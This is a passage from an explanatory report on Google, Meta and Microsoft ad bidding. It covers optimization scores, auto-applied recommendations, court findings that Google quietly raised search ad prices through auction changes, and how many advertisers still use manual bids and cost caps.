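The effect of the August change is harder to isolate in data from later weeks, because Google changed other things soon afterwards. On 1 September it began converting some Search campaigns to AI Max, a setting that matches ads to a wider range of queries, and it planned to remove a language setting from Search and Performance Max campaigns later that month. PPC Land (2026) counted three platform changes in four weeks and warned that advertisers could no longer hold one constant while examining another.

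The agency Grey Matter tracked 1,349 keywords in the accounts of 14 business-to-business advertisers. From April to September 2026, these keywords cost about 21% more per click than a year earlier, with a likely range of 1% to 44%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Same B2B Google Ads Keywords Cost About 21% More, Agency Data Shows* (2026). Only the last quarter of that period came after 17 August. Grey Matter controlled for the share of showings lost to budget, which the August change probably altered, so its estimate would exclude part of any effect the change had.

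The study is more useful as a check on Google's claim about smooth scaling. Among these advertisers, doubling a campaign's spending was associated with paying about 11% more per click for the same keywords, on top of the general increase in prices. The advertiser that came closest to quadrupling its budget paid 132% more per click, while the cost per click on the same company's brand keywords, which had a flat budget, rose by about 4%. These are correlations, but they are consistent with Ryan's objection to the slides that show returns staying the same when the budget increases fivefold.

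If the change had brought Google a large, immediate gain, its revenue might show it, but growth slowed in the third quarter. "Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion, 12% more than a year before. Search Engine Journal's *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%* reports that growth had been 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, and that analysts had expected about 15% in the third. Search and other revenue rose by $79 million from the second quarter to the third, compared with $2.38 billion between the same quarters of 2025.

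The average cost per click in the quarter was 4% higher than a year before, the same rate as over the first nine months, while growth in paid clicks slowed from 13% to 8%. If the new rule had pushed up prices across the whole market, the cost per click should have risen faster. But the figures cover every advertiser on Search as well as ads in Gmail, Maps and Google Play, and the new rule was fully in force for only about five of the quarter's thirteen weeks. Other things were also changing. Alphabet said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, which suggests that each search now leads to fewer ad clicks, and some advertisers blame AI-written answers that push ads down the page.

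Slower growth elsewhere could therefore hide a modest gain. A larger gain would have to come from advertisers raising their budgets in response to higher costs, and Alphabet's accounts would not separate that money from other growth in demand.

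## Optimization scores and auto-applied recommendations

When Google changed its target bidding in August 2026, it also told advertisers to apply the budget suggestions on their account's Recommendations page. The page lists changes Google proposes to an advertiser's settings, including budgets and cost targets. Google attaches a score to the proposals, and an advertiser can let Google apply some of them automatically.

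### How Google builds the score

The optimization score is Google's estimate of how well an account is set up, on a scale from 0 to 100%. According to *About optimization score*, Google calculates it in real time from the account's settings, statistics and recent history of recommendations. Each recommendation has an uplift, from under 0.1% to 100%, which reflects its effect on the campaign's results where Google can estimate it. Applying a recommendation with a 5% uplift raises the score by five points. The uplifts can add up to more than 100%, because applying one recommendation may make others irrelevant.

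Dismissing a recommendation also raises the score, so an advertiser can reach 100% by dismissing all of them. An advertiser with a high score may therefore have followed few or none of the recommendations. Google may show a dismissed recommendation again later.

The campaign's bid strategy determines what Google counts as an improvement. For a campaign with a target ROAS, the recommendations aim for more conversion value at a similar return, for example by widening the targeting and raising a budget that limits the campaign. An advertiser who keeps her budget small to control costs will lose points unless she dismisses the suggestion to raise it. Georgi Zayakov, a consultant at the agency Hutter Consult, said that this affects his smallest accounts most, and that raising the budget might add 13% to the score in some of them. Hopkins quotes him in *Does Optimization Score Affect Google Ads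 Performance*, along with Ginny Marvin, who said that the score doesn't influence the auction.

### Which recommendations loosen a limit

Google's *Types of recommendations* gives a reason for most of the proposals an advertiser may see. The table lists the proposals that most directly affect limits and, for comparison, two that don't loosen any. The last column shows whether Google can apply the change automatically.

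| Recommendation | Google's reason for showing it | Effect on limits | Auto-apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your budgets | The campaign missed at least 5% of its potential traffic last week | Loosens the budget | No |
| Adjust your budgets | In simulations, conversions rise proportionately more than CPA | Loosens the budget | No |
| Adjust your CPA targets | In simulations, conversions rise proportionately more than the target | Raises the target CPA | Yes |
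| Adjust your ROAS targets | In simulations, conversion value rises proportionately more than the target falls | Lowers the target ROAS | Yes |
| Fix low CPA targets | The campaign is unlikely to get conversions at its current target | Raises the target CPA | No |
| Turn on Smart Bidding Exploration | Campaigns that use it find more conversions on average | Accepts a lower ROAS on some searches | No |
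| Add broad match keywords | Broad match can bring more conversions within the targets | Widens keyword matching | Yes |
| Set a target CPA | The campaign has no target | Adds a cost target | Yes |
| Remove redundant keywords | The account has duplicates | None | Yes |

Broad match lets an ad appear on searches that are related to a keyword but worded differently. In the formal model it can only help, because it leaves the cost target in place and gives a bidder with accurate predictions more auctions to choose from. It can hurt if the predictions for unfamiliar searches are poor.

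None of the recommendations is to drop a target. The closest is "Bid more efficiently with Maximize conversions", which moves a campaign to a strategy limited only by its budget and would remove any ceiling the advertiser had set on each click with manual bids. "Set a target CPA" adds a limit, but Google describes its benefit as "setting a target and staying unconstrained by budget", so the target is supposed to replace the budget as the limit. Many other recommendations, such as repairing conversion tracking or adding images to ads, have nothing to do with limits.

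The reasons in the table leave out what a sale is worth to the advertiser. On the smooth cost curve with k = 1.6, raising a target CPA from $10 to $12 brings 36% more conversions for a 20% higher target. That meets Google's condition but lowers the profit of an advertiser who values a sale at $16, as does each further step up to a $16 target. On such a curve, conversions rise proportionately more than the target whenever k is below 2. (In the example Google showed when it launched its target simulator, conversions rose about 24% for a 26% higher target, so the condition would narrowly fail.) Raising the target from $8 to $10 also meets the condition, but it increases the advertiser's profit. She can tell which suggestions would help her only by working out what the extra conversions cost.

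In Search Engine Land's *Top Google Ads recommendations you should always ignore, use, or evaluate*, a practitioner reports that all 50 budget recommendations he reviewed would have cut the return significantly or at least doubled the cost per conversion. One proposed spending $46,200 more a week to gain $35,600 in conversion value, or 77 cents of sales for each extra dollar, which would lose money even if the goods cost nothing to make. The 50 recommendations come from one person's accounts, so they do not show how common such advice is.

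### What auto-apply can change

Auto-apply is off until someone with access to the account turns it on. According to Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, they can select individual types of recommendation or two bundles, "Maintain your ads" and "Grow your business". The first includes maintenance such as removing redundant keywords, and the second includes broad match and automated bidding, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Consolidates Manage Automatically Applied Recommendations In One Page* (2022). The selections apply to the whole account. Google offered over 17 types at launch, according to its *Optimize your campaigns more efficiently*, and a later guide, Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Auto Applied Recommendations*, put the number at 35.

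Once an advertiser has selected "Adjust your CPA targets" or "Adjust your ROAS targets" for auto-apply, Google can change a target without the advertiser approving each change. Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* states that auto-apply won't increase a budget. The page gives no maximum size for a change to a target.

Spending can still rise because a change in bids affects how much of its budget a campaign uses, as Search Engine Journal points out. If auto-apply raised a target from $10 to $12 on the price list with fifty conversions, a campaign with a $1,000 budget would spend $600 instead of $400.

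Raising the target of a campaign limited by its budget had no effect before August 2026, but it probably does now. Under the illustrative rationing rule, a campaign with a $120 budget gets 12 conversions at a $10 target but only 10 at a $12 target. Google's simulators often can't produce estimates for budget-limited campaigns, so recommendations to raise their targets may be rare. Google promised not to adjust anyone's targets automatically as part of the August change, but advertisers who had turned on auto-apply for targets had already given it permission to adjust them.

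Google lists upcoming changes in a queue, where the advertiser can dismiss them before they take effect. A History tab shows how often Google applied each type of recommendation in the past week, and the account's change history lists individual changes and the user who turned the feature on. Advertisers can also opt in to a weekly email summary. Unticking a type stops further changes of that kind. WordStream (2021), a vendor's guide, directs advertisers to the change history to reverse earlier changes and suggests checking it at least every 30 days.

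The logs were less complete at first. In November 2020, the consultant Lior Krolewicz found changes in a client's account that neither the client nor the agency had made. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Automatically Changing Some Campaigns Without Documenting In Change History* (2020) reported that the client was enrolled in an early test version of auto-apply, which recorded its changes only in a separate log. Google warns that the recorded opt-in date may be wrong for accounts that took part in that test before April 2021.

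A guide in Practical Ecommerce recommends auto-apply for routine cleanup, such as removing dead keywords, but advises against it for bid strategies because automatic switches make results too volatile.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's equivalent is the opportunity score, which ranges from 0 to 100 points. According to *Unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the Marketing API* (Redding, 2025), each recommendation earns points according to its estimated effect, which Meta bases on the account's characteristics and on gains in its own experiments. Redding adds that a high score does not guarantee performance.

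Meta's *Opportunity Score and Recommendations* includes proposals to raise budgets, widen audiences and show ads in more places, none of which concerns cost caps or bid caps. Meta suggests a larger budget when a campaign's cost per result is lower than in similar campaigns by the same advertiser or its peers. That cost is an average, so the next result may cost much more, as it does on the price list. In *Opportunity Score in Meta Ads Manager*, the practitioner Jon Loomer says he thinks the score turns applying recommendations into a game, and that this could work.

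Platforms also suggest amounts for the limits themselves, and an advertiser usually sees one when she sets up a cost cap. According to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), a suggestion that is too low costs the platform revenue and one that is too high puts advertisers off, so the best suggestion for the platform is one that lets the campaign spend its whole budget. If an advertiser accepts such a cap, her spending is limited mainly by her budget.

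Microsoft's score works like Google's, and it also rises when an advertiser dismisses a recommendation. Microsoft's auto-apply feature covers less than Google's. *Auto-apply recommendation settings* lists ads, keywords (including broad match) and repairs to conversion goals, but no budgets or cost targets. Advertisers have seven days to review a change before Microsoft applies it. However, when Microsoft released the feature in February 2022, it opted advertisers in by default to all five types then available. The settings page also lists a higher optimization score as a benefit of auto-apply, which follows from how the score is defined.

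### Agencies and sales representatives

Agencies that want Google's Partner badge need an optimization score of at least 70%. Google previously based the performance requirement on ad revenue and growth, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEMs Not Happy With New Google Partner Program Requirements*. The first version of the new rule, announced in 2020, gave no credit for dismissing recommendations, so agencies would have had to apply Google's advice to reach 70%. Search Engine Land's *Optimization scores, recommendations and their impact on Google Partner agencies* reported that an agency below the threshold would have 60 days to recover before losing its badge.

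After agencies objected, Google postponed the program and let dismissed recommendations count toward the score. It also dropped a plan to double the minimum ad spend, which stayed at $10,000 over 90 days, according to Search Engine Land. Google now tells agencies worried about conflicts with a client's interests that they can dismiss advice that doesn't fit, and that this is why the threshold isn't 100%.

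The higher tier, Premier Partner, gives agencies a stronger reason to loosen clients' limits. Google awards it to the top 3% of participating companies in each country, ranked partly by growth in existing clients' ad spending and the share of spending outside Search. An agency can reach a 70% score without raising any budgets, but a client whose spending stays flat doesn't add to the agency's growth.

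The conflict of interest predates these scores. *Use Cases and Outlooks for Automatic Analytics* (2018) warned that platforms have an incentive to recommend actions that inflate click prices, giving the example of a Microsoft suggestion to raise a keyword bid.

Practitioners also complain about the people who deliver the advice. Sarah Stemen, a consultant quoted by Hopkins, said that Google's representatives and interface push the score, which makes her hesitate even when the data support it. In May 2026, the shopping-ads specialist Emmanuel Flossie alleged that representatives were sending unsolicited commercial emails without a proper way to opt out. PPC Land (2026) reports that promotional emails urging advertisers to book calls with "Google ad experts" often come from outside firms writing on Google's behalf, and now have an unsubscribe link.

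Representatives can also place "proposed changes" in an account, but the advertiser has to click to apply them. Marvin replied that not all recommendations will be relevant, because advertisers know their business best, but that higher scores are associated with better results on average.

### Scores and results

Google's evidence for that average is its own data. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google said in 2020 that advertisers who raised their account's optimization score by 10 points saw 10% more conversions on average. In 2024 it claimed a 15% better conversion rate for the same increase. The 2020 figure doesn't show how spending changed, and an advertiser who raises her budget will nearly always get more conversions.

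Fluency, which sells marketing automation, ran its own study of 2 million account-days from August 2020 to November 2021. In accounts whose score rose by at least 10 points, the median cost per conversion fell 12% within a month, and the median gain in conversions was 10%. Together, these figures imply that spending hardly changed. Higher budgets and looser targets should raise the cost per conversion, so they probably didn't cause most of the improvement. Repairs are a more likely cause. Repairing conversion tracking can also produce these figures without any extra sales, because the account then records sales it used to miss.

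In a larger comparison, Hopkins of Optmyzr, which sells software for managing ad accounts, examined 17,380 accounts that had run for at least 90 days and spent between $500 and $1 million a month. Accounts with scores of 90 or more had a ROAS 186% higher than those below 70, and the lowest cost per conversion. But the accounts below 70 had the best conversion rate, which doesn't fit Google's 2024 claim.

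Only 5.5% of the accounts had accepted Google's recommendations. The best results came from the 333 accounts (about 2% of the sample) that had accepted some and had an optimization score of at least 90. Hopkins notes that the recommendations they accepted were mostly routine maintenance. Another 19% of all accounts scored at least 90 without accepting any.

The study compares different accounts at one time, so it can't show what would happen to an account that followed the advice. Cleaning up keywords couldn't plausibly cause a nearly threefold difference in ROAS. The sample also mixes online shops with businesses that collect sales leads, and ROAS means little for a business that doesn't assign values to its leads. Jyll Saskin Gales, a Google Ads coach, offered Hopkins a simpler explanation, that people who look after their accounts get both better scores and better results.

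A split test can separate the effect of the advice from differences between advertisers who follow it and those who don't. Think with Google, Google's marketing publication, describes one at Champ Study, an online education company. Champ Study divided its search traffic into two groups with identical settings and tested new ads, new bidding and wider keywords on one group, in three phases of three weeks each. After each phase, it made the same changes to the control group before starting the next. This design is much better than comparing scores, but the test covers a single advertiser, and Google chose to publish it.

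There is little academic evidence. *We Know What You Want* (2021) reports a live test of a recommendation system in May 2020, with advertisers at similar levels of spending in both groups. Those who saw recommendations did better overall than the control group, but the paper describes the improvement as not significant. Advertisers adopted 4.5% of the bid recommendations and 3.8% of the targeting recommendations. With so few recommendations adopted, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. If 4.5% of advertisers had adopted the advice and gained 20% each, the group's average would have risen by only 0.9%.

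Meta says it tests its recommendations in experiments and shows advertisers the average improvement, which is stronger evidence of cause than any correlation with a score. The results still depend on which sales Meta credits to its ads. Widening an audience to include people who were already planning to buy would appear to work even if the shop sold nothing more. eBay found this problem on a large scale when it experimented with its search ads, although *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* cautions that the result may apply only to companies with a similar market position.

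## Court and regulator findings on how platforms set ad prices

A platform needs an advertiser's consent to change her budget or cost target, but not to change the auction her bidder competes in. The best evidence of how Google has made such changes comes from United States v. Google, the antitrust case over search that the Justice Department and 11 states filed in October 2020. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and carriers to make its search engine the default. The court treated Google's freedom to raise ad prices as a sign of monopoly power, but raising them was not itself the violation.

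### Price rises that looked like noise

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized its pricing findings in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, which set the remedies. It found that Google had for years intentionally adjusted its auctions to raise the price of text ads without advertisers noticing. Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the ordinary "noise" of an auction, and it rarely announced them.

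According to closing slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), Jerry Dischler, who ran Google Ads, agreed in testimony that a 5% price increase would typically raise Google's revenue. He also said it was possible that Google had raised prices by 10% for some queries. Asked whether Google would keep enough advertisers to gain from a 15% increase, he replied only that the author of an internal document would probably say so. Search Engine Land's *Google quietly increases ad prices to meet targets, claims exec* reports that he also said Google tends not to tell advertisers about pricing changes.

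A small advertiser would struggle to notice a 5% increase in its cost per sale. By the earlier calculation, telling that increase apart from chance takes about 1,600 sales, or more than four years for a shop with 30 sales a month. Click prices are less noisy than sales, but they also move when competitors change their bids.

The court found that Google could raise prices without fear of losing advertisers. It also found that advertisers divide their search spending among search engines largely in line with the engines' market shares. This weakens the argument that a platform has to keep advertisers' returns competitive to keep their budgets, at least within search.

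Google did worry about advertisers leaving, however. In an internal paper on pricing strategy that the trial made public, Google (2023) distinguished two risks. Advertisers might respond directly to a price change, which Google thought it could manage by launching changes gradually and watching the results. The more serious risk was that advertisers would come to think the product had got worse and move their money away, perhaps permanently. This could take months or years and result from many launches together, so Google had little means of predicting it. Google supposed that at any time there is "some price or ROI ceiling" beyond which advertisers would no longer want the product, where ROI is return on investment, the quantity that a cost target limits.

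### One auction with a pricing knob

A second-price auction earns the seller little when the second-highest bid is low. An internal Google slide deck lists this as a failure of the format and adds that minimum prices don't fully solve it, because they are generally lower than the price a good competitor would set. The deck concludes that "we need pricing mechanisms with pricing knobs".

One such knob, which Google calls squashing, narrows the differences between ads' predicted click rates. Suppose the shoe shop from the first section competes with one rival for a single position, and an ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate.

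1. The shop bids $0.80 and has a predicted click rate of 10%, for a score of 0.080. The rival bids $1.10 at 5%, for a score of 0.055.
2. The shop wins. It pays the lowest price per click that would still beat the rival, which is 0.055 / 10% = $0.55.
3. With squashing, Google counts the rival's click rate as 5.5% instead of 5%. The rival's score rises to 0.0605.
4. The shop still wins, but now pays $0.605, or 10% more. Neither advertiser has changed its bid, and the searcher sees the same ad.

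Too much squashing can reduce Google's revenue. If the rival bids $1.50, its score without squashing is 0.075, and the shop wins at $0.75 a click. If squashing counts the rival's click rate as 5.5%, its score rises to 0.0825 and it wins at about $1.45 a click. But only 5% of searchers click the rival's ad, so a thousand showings earn Google about $73 instead of $75. Google's deck lists such lost clicks as a drawback of squashing, along with the risk that advertisers lower their bids or leave.

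The Justice Department described a more direct version, called Momiji, which Google launched in 2017. According to Search Engine Land, it inflated the runner-up's bid and raised the winner's price by 15%. In the first auction above, Google would count the rival's bid as about $1.27, so the shop would pay about $0.63.

A third knob randomizes the order of the ads. Google's *rGSP AQER* (2019), another internal deck, describes an auction that sometimes swaps two ads with close scores. If the shop's score is 0.080 and the rival's is 0.075, the shop may lose the top position in some auctions it would otherwise have won, unless it bids enough to widen the gap. A higher bid therefore buys more clicks even when the shop already ranks first, and Google can charge for them. The deck calls this method "more principled" than Google's earlier one, which attached the extra charge to particular ad features,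 because the new method applies to every ad and gives advertisers no reason to turn features off.

Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, agreed at trial that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm. "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer," he said, in testimony quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice.

Google argued in its defense that advertisers never pay more than their maximum bid. This is true in the example, where the shop bids $0.80 and pays $0.605. The limit protects an advertiser who bids by hand, because she chooses the maximum herself. When she sets a cost target instead, Google's software chooses the bid, often well above the target, so her protection comes from her budget and average cost.

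### Which bidders absorb a price rise

The shop in the example pays 10% more per click without breaking any of its limits. At a 4% conversion rate, its cost per sale on these clicks rises from $13.75 to about $15.13, still under its $20 target. The effect of a price rise on a whole campaign depends on which limit binds. The table shows the effect of raising every price on the price list by 10%, with the target treated as a ceiling.

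| Bidder | Binding limit | Before | After a 10% rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 target, ample budget | None; it already buys everything on the list | 50 conversions for $600 | 50 for $660 |
| $10 target, $120 budget | Budget | 20 for $120 | about 19 for $120 |
| $10 target, ample budget | Target | 40 for $400 | about 35 for $347 |

The first bidder pays the whole increase. Its average cost rises from $12 to $13.20, which its target allows, so the software has no reason to lower its bids. The second also stays within its limits, but its budget fixes what it spends, so the platform earns no more from it. The third is held back by its target and spends that amount on each conversion, so the platform earns less from it when it wins fewer conversions.

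A binding cost target therefore makes it unprofitable for the platform to raise that advertiser's prices. The model in which an auctioneer can't commit to its rules relies on the same effect. But if an advertiser sets a loose target as a safety margin, the platform has room to raise prices without her software counteracting the increase.

This account is an inference from the formal model, and no court or regulator appears to have made such a finding. The court's findings concern prices and Google's market power, not how autobidders respond. Search Engine Land reported that, after Dischler's testimony, some marketers voiced suspicion that Google manipulates Smart Bidding for profit.

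Dischler's testimony offers some indirect evidence of slack targets. He said that a 5% price increase typically raised Google's revenue. If binding cost targets had constrained every advertiser, a general increase would have cut revenue, so some advertisers must have been paying more without reaching a limit. They may have been manual bidders with room under their maximum bids rather than autobidders with slack targets, so the testimony doesn't show how common slack targets are.

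Cost targets could also help a platform find the ceiling assumed in Google's pricing paper. An advertiser who sets a target states how much she will pay on average, and the platform can compare that with what she pays now. The trial documents do not show that Google set prices this way. A platform that did would raise prices mainly in auctions won by bidders with slack. For campaigns limited by budget, Google's August 2026 change removes this slack without changing the auction's pricing rule.

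### Disclosure ordered, controls refused

The remedies opinion requires Google to disclose material changes to its text ad auctions. The plaintiffs had asked for a monthly report of every change, but Google objected that this would be burdensome and might reveal trade secrets. The court accepted that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. It instead told the plaintiffs and a new Technical Committee to define which changes are material, focusing on launches that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a threshold percentage.

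The threshold matters because the court had found that Google raised prices in small steps. Five increases of 2% compound to more than 10%, but none would reach a 3% threshold applied to each launch separately. The duty covers the auction but not the bidding software, so it might not apply to a change in how Google's autobidder treats a target, even though such a change could raise what advertisers pay.

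The court refused three other requests that would have given advertisers more data or control:

- **Search query data.** The plaintiffs wanted figures for every ad shown, including those nobody clicked. In 2020, Google had reduced what it told advertisers about the searches behind little-clicked ads, and the court had counted this as an effect of its monopoly. But Google already provided nearly all the requested measures in aggregate. The court agreed that more data would benefit advertisers but saw little evidence that it would increase competition.
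- **Exact match.** Until 2014, an advertiser could restrict an ad to searches that matched her keyword exactly or with minor grammatical variations. Google removed the option, which brought more bidders into each auction and raised prices. The court had found this to be another effect of the monopoly, but it declined to restore the option.
- **Real-time exports.** The court found no connection between its liability findings and a demand for detailed data from Google's analytics products.

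The court considered automated bidding in its decision on exact match. Google's expert said that automated bidding had eliminated or reduced the need for exact match, and a Google vice president testified that it had largely replaced the option. The plaintiffs' expert, Kinshuk Jerath, replied that keywords decide which searches an ad can enter, while autobidding decides only how much to bid. The court thought his claim that exact match "would be useful" was too weak to justify ordering a product change more than a decade later. Autobidding does not always substitute for exact match, however, because an autobidder with a slack target can buy clicks on loosely related searches at poor returns and still meet its average, while an exact keyword would keep the ad out of those auctions.

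A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dated 5 December, dealt with the details of the final judgment. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), and the court set their term at six years. In its appeal brief in May, Google argued that Apple and Mozilla had chosen its search engine on merit and that its agreements had not harmed competition. In July, the Justice Department and the states defended the ruling and asked the appeals court to consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Google filed its final brief in October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according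 to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). Google wants the whole ruling overturned, which would also end the duty to disclose auction changes.

The Technical Committee has also worked recently on a different remedy. In November, it told the court that Google could share its search results with AI companies (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

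### Display auctions and European regulators

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority raised similar concerns before the American trial. Its market study *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020) estimated that Google's search ads cost 30% to 40% more than Bing's for comparable searches. That gap alone does not prove overcharging, since a click from Google may be worth more. The authority also concluded that advertisers found it hard to understand or challenge the platforms' decisions. Automated bidding makes those decisions even harder to check, because the platform both chooses the bids and reports the results.

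A separate American case concerns display ads on other companies' websites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* records that a court in Virginia found Google liable on 17 April 2025 for unlawfully acquiring and maintaining monopoly power. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), Judge Leonie Brinkema declined on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell its ad exchange or publisher software, and instead ordered changes to how the display auction works.

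An internal Google document from that case links bidder design to the platform's revenue. It discusses Google's move to first-price auctions in display advertising, which also ended "last look", the advantage of seeing competing bids before bidding. Simply converting old bids to the new format would have cost 30% of revenue in AdWords, Google's main buying tool at the time, and 10% in its tool for larger buyers. According to the document, the new "smart bidder" had to be good enough to recover the loss. Recovering it would not necessarily have harmed advertisers, because some of that revenue would have come from auctions they wanted to win. But the document also says there was no guarantee of bidders that would be good for all advertisers, publishers and Google.

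In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its display business. It found, among other things, that Google's buying tools had favored Google's own exchange when placing bids, and that Google Ads had mostly avoided competing exchanges. These findings cover where the bidding software placed advertisers' bids, but not how high it set them.

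## Usage data and practitioner accounts: advertisers who keep caps and manual bids

Advertisers can still set their own bids on Google, though they can no longer limit their ads to exact keywords. On Google and Meta, they can also cap what the platform's software bids or pays. Most figures on how many advertisers use these options come from companies that sell advertising software or services, and none covers a whole platform.

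### The controls that remain

On Google, manual CPC lets advertisers set a maximum bid per click for each keyword. They used to have to open a section labeled "Select a bid strategy directly (not recommended)" to choose it. In January 2026 the option appeared in the main setup menu as "Manually set bids", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Manual CPC Bid Selection Streamlined* (2026). Search Engine Land interpreted the change as Google acknowledging that experienced advertisers and niche campaigns still need manual bids.

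Advertisers have few manual controls over Google's autobidder apart from the bid limits in portfolio strategies. Airvault (2026) notes in *How to Change Your Bidding Strategy in Google Ads?* that conversion-based bidding ignores nearly all the adjustments manual bidders rely on, although reducing bids by 100% for a type of device still excludes it.

Google has withdrawn enhanced CPC, which adjusted an advertiser's manual bid according to the chance of a conversion. It ended for Search and Display campaigns in the week of 31 March 2025, according to Google's *Your guide to Smart Bidding*. Campaigns whose owners had not chosen another strategy by then now effectively run on manual CPC, so some campaigns that look manual may belong to advertisers who never decided to bid by hand.

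Meta has no keyword bids, but it still offers a cost cap, a minimum ROAS and a bid cap. It has withdrawn an older strategy, target cost, which aimed for a steady average cost.

### How many advertisers use them

The most recent count for Google is *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025) by Adalysis, which sells software for managing search ads. It covers 16,825 Search campaigns over three months of 2025. Among campaigns that had conversions and did not target the advertiser's own brand name, 9% used manual CPC and 15% used Maximize clicks, which buys as many clicks as the budget allows. Maximize conversions was the most common strategy, followed by Target CPA. Of the more than 1,500 campaigns with no conversions in 90 days, 13% used manual CPC.

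The 9% includes some advertisers who set bids with their own scripts, because Google labels a campaign manual whenever Google's software isn't setting the bids. Adalysis doubts there are many. The count may also include campaigns left over from enhanced CPC. Manual bidding's share of spending is probably below 9%, since large campaigns tend to use targets. More than half of the campaigns with over 1,000 conversions a month used Target CPA, as did 60% of brand campaigns.

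*The Impact of Bidding Strategies on Google Ads Performance*, by Hopkins, has the largest sample on bid caps. It covers 14,584 accounts belonging to customers of her employer, Optmyzr, each spending between $1,500 and $5 million a month. Search Engine Land covered the results in September 2024. Most of these advertisers used no bid cap. Most of those on Maximize conversions also left the optional target empty, while most of those on Maximize conversion value set one. The figures on targets are the closest available measure of how many advertisers took the default after Google's 2021 merger, but they are imperfect because the study also counts Target CPA as a separate strategy.

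There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of Google Ads spending that runs on manual bids. Visionary Marketing (2026), an agency, puts Smart Bidding at 84% of spending in 2026, enhanced CPC at 13% and manual CPC at 3%. But Google withdrew enhanced CPC from Search and Display in 2025, so the 13% can hardly be right. If that money now runs on manual bids, the manual share is 16% instead of 3%. The figures also seem to cover the agency's own clients, not all of Google Ads. On another page, Visionary Marketing (2026) warns that no public figure exists for the share of British spending in AI-managed campaigns.

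There is no broad sample of bid strategies for Meta. Common Thread Collective, an agency for online shops, puts almost all of its clients' Meta spending under some cost control. The agency's *Taylor Holiday and Andrew Faris Debate Meta Cost Controls* (2026) analyzes $200 million of that spending, from 253 accounts between March 2025 and July 2026. Most of it ran on minimum ROAS, and about $3 million, or 1.5%, ran on bid caps. Holiday, the agency's chief executive, says cost caps had dominated two years earlier. Faris, who runs another agency, knows of no other agency that uses cost controls so uniformly. The sample therefore shows that some buyers use cost controls on a large scale, but not how common those buyers are.

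Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) found that Advantage+, Meta's most automated campaign type, took 39% of the average brand's spending on Meta in 2024. Haus, a company that runs advertising experiments, calls the remaining campaigns manual. In those campaigns people choose the audiences and budgets, but Meta's software still sets the bids, with or without a cap, so their share of spending does not measure how common manual bidding is.

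### Why they keep them

An autobidder needs conversions to learn from, and many campaigns get too few. Airvault estimates that an autobidder can take up to 50 conversions, or about three conversion cycles, to settle after a change of strategy. Adalysis found that most campaigns on Maximize conversions get fewer than ten a month, so 50 would take more than five months. Optmyzr argues that Smart Bidding is often a poor fit for business-to-business sellers and niche manufacturers. It recommends rules that the advertiser writes and software applies, such as stopping a campaign when it reaches a spending limit.

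Bidding by hand does not solve the problem of having few conversions. In Hopkins' data, manual campaigns also did better when they had more conversions. With eight sales a month, chance alone typically moves the count by 35%, and a person reading the report can't tell that from a real change any better than a program can.

**Distrust of reported conversions.** Seer Interactive, an agency, advises scrutinizing any platform that reports on its own incrementality (the sales its ads caused). Haus checks such reports with experiments that compare sales with and without the ads. Those experiments found that Meta's Advantage+ over-reported by 12 percentage points relative to manual campaigns. But Meta under-reported by 15% on average when it counted only sales within seven days of a click.

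A cap does not correct for a gap between reported and real sales, since the software measures costs against reported conversions. An advertiser can correct the target instead. In Common Thread Collective's *Min ROAS Works. Cost Per Result Doesn't* (2026), a shop needs a true return of 2.0, and an experiment has shown that each reported dollar stands for $1.20 of real sales. The agency sets the target at about 1.8, although 2.0 / 1.2 is 1.67.

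**Control of marginal cost.** An average cost target allows expensive conversions if cheap ones offset them, while a bid cap limits the bid in every auction. TheOptimizer's *Meta Ads Bidding in 2026*, a vendor's guide, quotes the advertiser Mathias Schrøder, who decided to put profit ahead of revenue and then had his most profitable year, which he credits to bid caps. A cap can also leave part of the budget unspent. In the guide's example, a campaign with a $500 daily budget spends only $200 on some days because too few auctions are cheap enough.

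Common Thread Collective moved from cost caps to minimum return on ad spend (ROAS) because it found the right cap hard to set when order values vary widely. One of its clients sells home goods, with an average order of $1,027, a median of $512 and a most common order of $141. If the shop wants a ROAS of 2, dividing the average order by 2 gives a cap of about $513. The software could then pay several times what a $141 order brings in.

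### Capped against uncapped campaigns

Aggarwal and colleagues, like Google, argue for automation on the grounds that software can adjust bids auction by auction with less work for the advertiser. Most tests of that claim come from the platforms. Yang and colleagues ran a live test at Baidu in which 670 advertisers replaced their keyword bids with a target CPA, and also followed a group of such advertisers for a year. They report that the automated system beat manual bidding in both studies. Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding* reports that Smart Bidding earned loveholidays, a travel company, 57% more profit than the firm's own bidding system had. Google selected that case and gives no test design for the figure. Neither comparison bears on caps, since Baidu's automated bidders had a cost limit themselves.

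No published randomized test seems to compare capped with uncapped campaigns on Google or Meta. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Haus' customers ran Meta's Advantage+ against manual campaigns. Advantage+ had a 2.4% higher return on ad spend in Meta's own reports. But when the experiments counted only sales caused by the ads, 58% of brands did better with manual campaigns, and Advantage+ had a 12% lower return on ad spend on average while spending 18% less a day. If returns diminish with spending, the gap would have been wider at equal budgets.

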